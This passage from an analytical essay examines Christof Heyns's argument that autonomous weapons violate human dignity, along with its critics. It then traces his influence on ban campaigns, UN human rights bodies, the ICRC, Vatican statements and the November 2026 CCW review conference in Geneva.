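His main point stands, however. Heyns never showed that soldiers have a right to mercy, or even to the chance of it. In *Fighting Machines* (2021), Dan Saxon avoids this difficulty by arguing that the weapons violate the dignity of the people who use them, because software takes over the reasoning of soldiers and commanders as the weapons become faster. Heyns had made a similar claim about the side that deploys the weapons. This argument doesn't depend on what the enemy deserves, but it assumes that soldiers exercise moral judgement, which they don't always do.

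### Could a precise machine protect dignity?

The German philosopher and theologian Bernhard Koch suggests in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that autonomous weapons might be an improvement from the standpoint of dignity if they killed at once. In many wars, imprecise weapons have left people to die slowly without effective medical care, reduced to their bodily functions in front of others. The essay, published in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, began as a 2022 conference talk.

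This is a good argument for precise weapons, but not yet for autonomous ones. A guided missile kills just as quickly whether a person or a computer chose its target. Sharkey similarly argues that if sensors could reduce civilian casualties, an army can give the information they gather to human commanders. This reply fails only where human control makes an attack less accurate, perhaps because an enemy has jammed communications or events are moving too fast for a person to keep up.

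Kahn constructs cases that can't be answered so easily. In one, an officer fighting a just war has to take a vital position, and believes that the only soldiers available will attack civilians. A highly advanced autonomous weapon could take the position and would seldom mistake a civilian for a combatant. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapon, and requires it if taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. In another version, well-behaved soldiers are available but the weapon is even more accurate, and Kahn thinks the officer must use it unless there is some other reason not to.

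Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine expresses contempt for the soldiers it kills. But he distinguishes "basic" dignity, which torture, rape and enslavement violate because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life, from less urgent kinds. He argues that failing to protect civilians when one could is probably a violation of basic dignity, while contempt towards combatants is not. Protecting civilians therefore takes priority over avoiding that contempt. He admits to stating this ranking "rather dogmatically".

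Heyns would have rejected the ranking, because he thought a killing without human judgement violated the right to life, and no right is more basic. Still, Kahn's cases show that dignity can count both for and against autonomous weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the debate in a more familiar way, as a conflict between people who want to reduce harm and people who think delegating the decision to kill violates dignity "regardless of outcomes". That leaves out the dignity of the civilians whom a better weapon would have spared. Kahn acknowledged that his cases were hypothetical when he wrote them in July 2022, but Heyns meant his argument to hold for future machines as well.

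After raising his own objection, Koch goes on to argue that whoever kills a human being should at least know they are doing so. A machine without consciousness can't know this, so it destroys a person as it might move a pile of stones or potatoes. But a bullet doesn't know it either, so the argument works only if the machine is the killer and not the tool of somebody who does know. Koch himself says that the argument "probably stands on shaky ground".

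### Is there one property that makes all these weapons wrong?

Kahn argues that anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity must find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. He says supporters of such a ban have struggled to agree on one.

The usual arguments that autonomous weapons pose a distinct threat to dignity fail. No weapon understands the value of life, so a lack of understanding doesn't set autonomous ones apart. Koch expects the same objection to the claim that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, since other military systems do that too. And some autonomous weapons don't target people at all. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a definition that specifies separately how autonomous a weapon is and whether it is designed to be lethal. It notes that even high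 explosive can be non-lethal if soldiers use it only against objects. An autonomous weapon that attacks only empty radar stations may be dangerous, but it doesn't clearly violate anyone's dignity.

But Kahn's test is stricter than it needs to be. An objectionable property is still objectionable when other weapons share it, and campaigners may have good reasons to begin with the newest weapons. Heyns did not object to every autonomous weapon, but he defined the ones he wanted to ban by their lack of meaningful human control and then argued that dignity requires such control. Without an account of what counts as control, and why, the argument is circular.

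### Can Heyns allow programming in advance?

Heyns objected to deciding "in advance, in the abstract" to kill, yet he allowed that writing a program and keeping a real power to override it might amount to meaningful human control. This is a difficulty for his account of control because programmers do their work in advance in both cases, so only the power to override can distinguish them.

Human supervision might meet the dignity objection by adding a human judgement at the time of the attack. If a supervisor can see the target, has time to think and lets the attack go ahead, somebody has considered the case. Heyns would then be objecting to programs that nobody can correct, which is a consistent position.

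Heyns wanted a human to judge that force was warranted in each particular case, but a weapon with a human override fires unless someone objects. A supervisor who is watching forty weapons at once, or looking at the wrong screen, hasn't made that judgment, even if they could have intervened. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty suggests that a veto is not enough. In the decision he cited, the UN Human Rights Committee held that a prisoner's right to seek a pardon did not make up for a sentence that left the judge no discretion.

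It would also be hard to check whether anyone had judged the case. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control. An outsider would then often be unable to tell whether a death had violated someone's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But checking is harder with an override, because even the army's own records might not show whether the supervisor was paying attention.

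Other passages in the 2017 article suggest a better way to reconcile the two positions. Heyns argues that if an operator sends a weapon into an area with no civilians, the operator, not the machine, has made the decisions about distinction and proportionality. If a programmer gives a weapon a particular face to look for, the programmer has chosen the target, although a long delay before the attack could weaken that human control. In both examples, the advance decision is acceptable without an override because it concerns a known place or person and the weapon acts soon afterwards.

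On this reading, deciding in advance, as every gunner does, can be acceptable, depending on how much the person knew when making the decision and how much could change before the weapon fired. Heyns's position is then consistent, but it no longer draws a sharp line, because the principle of dignity doesn't determine how many minutes may pass or how large the area may be. In the area without civilians, the operator has also judged the attack without considering any of the enemy soldiers as individuals. Heyns's argument therefore supports strict limits on time, area and targets more directly than it supports the claim that death by algorithm is always an affront.

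### Should a ban rest on dignity?

Rosert and Sauer think campaigners should put dignity first. They agree that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, but they warn that an argument based on this has a possible "expiration date", since better technology might one day solve the problem. The objection to letting machines decide who dies would still apply however good their sensors became. The argument about civilians also implies that killing soldiers with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt, so states might settle for restricting the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas.

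Sharkey wants a ban too, but advises against relying on dignity alone. She sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three types:

- Machines can't comply with the law of war, now or in the near future.
- Decisions to kill require human judgement and control. Arguments from dignity belong here.
- The weapons would make wars more likely and the world less stable.

She accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways. But people understand dignity differently across cultures and periods, and many other things violate it too, including other weapons and, in her view, leaving old people entirely in the care of robots. Dignity therefore gives little reason to single out autonomous weapons. She recommends combining the three types of objection or choosing the one that suits the audience, since politicians may care most about instability and lawyers about human judgement.

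Sharkey finds the first type most convincing because, in 2019, she saw no good reason to expect machines to come to understand human situations. Progress in AI could weaken that argument more than the others, so Rosert and Sauer are right to want one that will last. The dignity argument lasts partly because no test of a weapon could count against it, but that also means no test result will persuade a government that doubts it. The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, since Rosert and Sauer say they favour using every valid argument. Koch, who tried to repair the dignity argument, doubted that it would persuade enough people across different religions and cultures to support a treaty, and advised the campaign to give weight to the security risks.

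## How far did Heyns's work shape the campaigns for a ban?

Human rights groups, the Red Cross and two popes have made statements about machines and killing that resemble Heyns's. The resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them, since many people could conclude on their own that a machine shouldn't decide who dies. A citation or a record that he helped with the drafting is better evidence. By that standard, Heyns clearly influenced the secular campaigners and several human rights bodies, but little evidence connects him to the Vatican's statements.

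### From human rights to disarmament

In November 2013, less than six months after the debate on Heyns's report, the members of the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met to do so in May 2014. In *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework*, an essay for a memorial volume on Heyns, Chengeta notes that the talks followed the report. France had suggested the CCW during the debate on the report, which is better evidence of a connection than the order of events alone. Heyns therefore helped to start the process, although France was partly offering a substitute for what he had asked for.

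Heyns welcomed the move in a short passage of his next annual report, dated 1 April 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) reproduces the passage. He called the move "an important and serious step forward" and warned that a lasting solution would be less likely if either the disarmament bodies or the human rights bodies dealt with the subject alone.

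The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies only in armed conflict, and its amended protocol on mines and booby-traps expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would probably not cover police who used them on a crowd, or a state that used them to kill a suspected terrorist in a country at peace. Chengeta considers whether a wartime ban might carry over to policing anyway, but gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as a counterexample. It forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use them.

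Some governments also wanted to keep human rights out of the text. On 3 December 2021 Israel asked the CCW's expert group to delete the words "international human rights law" from a draft report, because the CCW deals with humanitarian law. India supported Israel and said it would not agree even if delegates discussed the matter "till the cows go home". The eleven guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 state that humans must remain responsible for the use of force, but they do not mention human rights or dignity.

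The change of venue hurt the dignity argument in particular, because the law of war allows soldiers from the outset to kill enemy soldiers, the people Heyns meant to protect. Chengeta adds that values such as dignity and compassion are a poor basis for consensus because states understand them differently.

Still, the CCW had advantages over the Human Rights Council. Its members include the major military powers, as Canada pointed out in 2021, and a protocol would bind the states that joined it, while the Council can only make recommendations. The Council returned to the subject in October 2022, when it asked its advisory committee to study how new military technology affects human rights.

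Chengeta treats the Group of Governmental Experts, which CCW states created in 2016 to continue the talks, as the High Level Panel that Heyns had wanted, which is a generous reading. Heyns had asked for specialists who would report within a year, but the group consists of government delegations that need consensus to adopt anything, and it was still meeting in 2026.

### Campaigners and the Red Cross

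The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots acknowledged its debt to Heyns. Nine days before the 2013 debate, it published a synopsis of his report and urged every country to carry out its recommendations. When he died, Conboy's *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns* described him on the campaign's behalf as "an ally, a mentor and a friend" and quoted his 2013 report. A few days before his death, he had recorded a video for the campaign asking governments to listen to scientists.

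Conboy also credited Heyns with being the first to bring formal international attention to these weapons, but Alston had told the General Assembly about them in 2010, though only Heyns gave them a report of their own. The campaign did not get its aim from Heyns, since it was already calling for a ban two years before he did. It also influenced him. Its members had advised him on the 2013 report, and he took a central premise from Asaro, who had co-founded one of the campaign's member groups. Heyns mainly gave the campaign the authority of a UN office and some memorable sentences.

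Human Rights Watch is a similar case. Its 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, was mostly about whether the weapons could obey the law of war. In May 2014, the day before the CCW talks opened, it published *Shaking the Foundations*, in which Docherty argued that the weapons also threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. Her citation of Heyns's 2013 report documents his influence on the broader human rights case.

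It is harder to say who led on dignity. Heyns named a right to dignity in the April 2014 report and developed the argument in his talk to the CCW, in the same week that Human Rights Watch published. Asaro's 2012 article already had "the dehumanization of lethal decision-making" in its subtitle. A small circle of people who knew each other's work probably arrived at the argument at about the same time.

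The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also had contact with Heyns, who spoke about accountability at an expert meeting it held in March 2014. In a 2018 paper on ethics, the ICRC set out the argument that it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are, and that handing the decision to a machine undermines the dignity of combatants as well as civilians. This is very close to Heyns's argument, and Chengeta cites it next to Heyns's 2017 article. But the ICRC has defended the "principles of humanity" in the law of war for more than a century and could have reached the same conclusion independently, so the evidence does not show that Heyns changed its position.

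The rule the ICRC proposed in 2021 also differs from his. The ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and to rule out using any autonomous weapon against people. Read literally, that would forbid even the weapon sent into a building to kill one enemy commander, which Heyns was provisionally willing to allow. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide how much control is enough.

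### Where Heyns helped to write the rules

Heyns's influence is easiest to establish in the human rights bodies. A General Comment is such a body's official interpretation of a treaty, and it carries weight with courts and governments but doesn't bind states as the treaty does.

Heyns and colleagues at the University of Pretoria helped the African Commission draft its General Comment No. 3 on the right to life, adopted in November 2015. He later quoted the comment in support of his dignity argument, but it isn't independent confirmation of his views because he helped draft it. Besides setting out a broad idea of a dignified life, the comment states that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. For policing it goes further and requires officers to remain personally in control of the release of force. The comment covers both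 war and peacetime, which the CCW can't do, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

In early 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, presented a joint report to the Human Rights Council on how states should manage demonstrations. They recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Heyns was stating his own position, so the report shows only that he had persuaded a colleague to share it.

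The UN Human Rights Committee issued General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, in October 2018. Heyns had joined the Committee in 2017, but other members led the drafting, so the text as a whole can't be credited to him. General Comment No. 36 describes autonomous weapons as "lacking in human compassion and judgement" and concludes that states should not develop them or put them into operation unless someone has established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This is closer to Heyns's 2013 position, which put the burden of proof on states that wanted the weapons, than to his 2017 view that no proof of accuracy would be enough. However, it also covers development, which he had left out of his moratorium.

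Two years later the Committee adopted General Comment No. 37, on peaceful assembly, and this time Heyns was the rapporteur who guided the drafting. It says that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force to participants in an assembly without meaningful human intervention. This is the firmest rule he helped obtain, and it concerns police use, which the CCW had dropped. It may have been easier to agree on because few governments admitted planning to use such weapons on demonstrators.

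### The Holy See and other religious bodies

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, was not among the twenty states that spoke about Heyns's report in May 2013. A year later, its ambassador told the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons that decisions over life and death need meaningful human involvement. It has kept to that position. According to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021), Monsignor John Putzer told the CCW in December 2021 that weapons need "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" because only humans understand the results of their actions.

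In June 2024, Pope Francis asked the G7 leaders to ban autonomous weapons and said that people must keep proper control over the choices AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it". The Holy See repeated the sentence in a statement to the CCW that year. The notes to that statement refer to the Holy See's own 2021 working paper. The notes to the August 2024 statement in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) cite Francis and the same paper, but not Heyns.

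The Catholic Church had its own idea of dignity long before Heyns's report. Catholic teaching grounds it in the belief, from the Book of Genesis, that God created human beings in his own image. Pope John XXIII based an account of human rights on dignity in his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. Two years later, in *Gaudium et Spes*, the bishops of the Second Vatican Council condemned working conditions that treat people as mere tools, and described obedience to conscience as "the very dignity of man". These two ideas correspond to the two parts of Heyns's argument, that the machine treats its target as an object and that its users give up a moral choice. A common origin explains the resemblance at least as well as borrowing from Heyns does. Heyns himself noticed the overlap, writing in a passage quoted in Aronson's *Science, technology, and human rights* that an emphasis on hope "underlies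 many religious and other world views".

The Holy See and Heyns also differ on what machines can do. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* holds that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law". Heyns thought they might comply, and designed his objection to hold even if they did. The Vatican's argument makes moral agency a condition of obeying the law, so critics can reply that a machine can stay within the rules on targeting without understanding them.

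The closest echo of Heyns that I can point to is recent, and it is still only an echo.

*Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (Altieri, 2026) quotes the Vatican diplomat Pacho, who warned in February 2026 that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, human moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear. Heyns had also worried about the weapon becoming the warrior. Pacho called for an immediate moratorium on both development and use, which is broader than the one Heyns proposed.

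Pope Leo XIV made AI the main subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is among the highest forms of papal teaching. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel with the patient rebuilding of Jerusalem and warns against reducing people to data, performance and targets. Heyns had similarly complained that a machine sees its target as zeros and ones, but Leo's imagery comes from the Bible. At the presentation, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

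Pope Leo repeated the phrase on 30 October, encouraging the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he wanted decisions about life and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He also referred to his predecessor, Francis.

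The Holy See then submitted a working paper to the November conference. Two of its section titles include "human dignity", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which describes the paper as building on earlier papal and Vatican statements. The Holy See asks for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons, and a prohibition on those that "target human beings" or that can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains that the moratorium would apply while states negotiate a binding treaty to regulate the remaining systems. The moratorium resembles the one Heyns proposed in 2013, but the ban on targeting people is much closer to the ICRC's 2021 proposal than to his test of human control.

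InfoVaticana also reports that in the same week Cardinal Michael Czerny said the pope considers just war theory outdated. The working paper does not address that debate. But Leveringhaus's objection, that respect for dignity would rule out ordinary weapons too, is less of a problem for a Church that doubts whether any war can be just.

Other religious groups also supported a ban early on. In November 2014 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published an interreligious declaration in which more than seventy religious leaders and faith-based organisations, among them the Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu, called for a ban. They described robotic warfare as an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life. PAX had helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had endorsed Heyns's report, so it is plausible that the report influenced the declaration indirectly. The appeal to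 sacredness, however, did not come from Heyns, who made his case without it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, were using moral language as strong as Heyns's. In a joint appeal in August, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026). They urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

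Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the meeting. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These states support a treaty, but not necessarily the dignity argument. A government can want binding rules because it fears for its civilians or because its neighbours are buying the weapons.

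Decisions required consensus, so each of the 128 member states had a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news agencies'. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disagreement between delegations. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

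States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but left open whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

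Russia and the United States had told the CCW in earlier years that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, much as Britain had told the Human Rights Council in 2013. After thirteen years of hearing the dignity argument from Heyns and others, the governments that most needed persuading had not changed their positions. The dispute on the last night was over verbs and legal form.

The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines took that route in the 1990s. Russia and the United States couldn't block the resulting treaty, though they could refuse to join it. The treaty could cover both war and policing, as Heyns had wanted since 2013.
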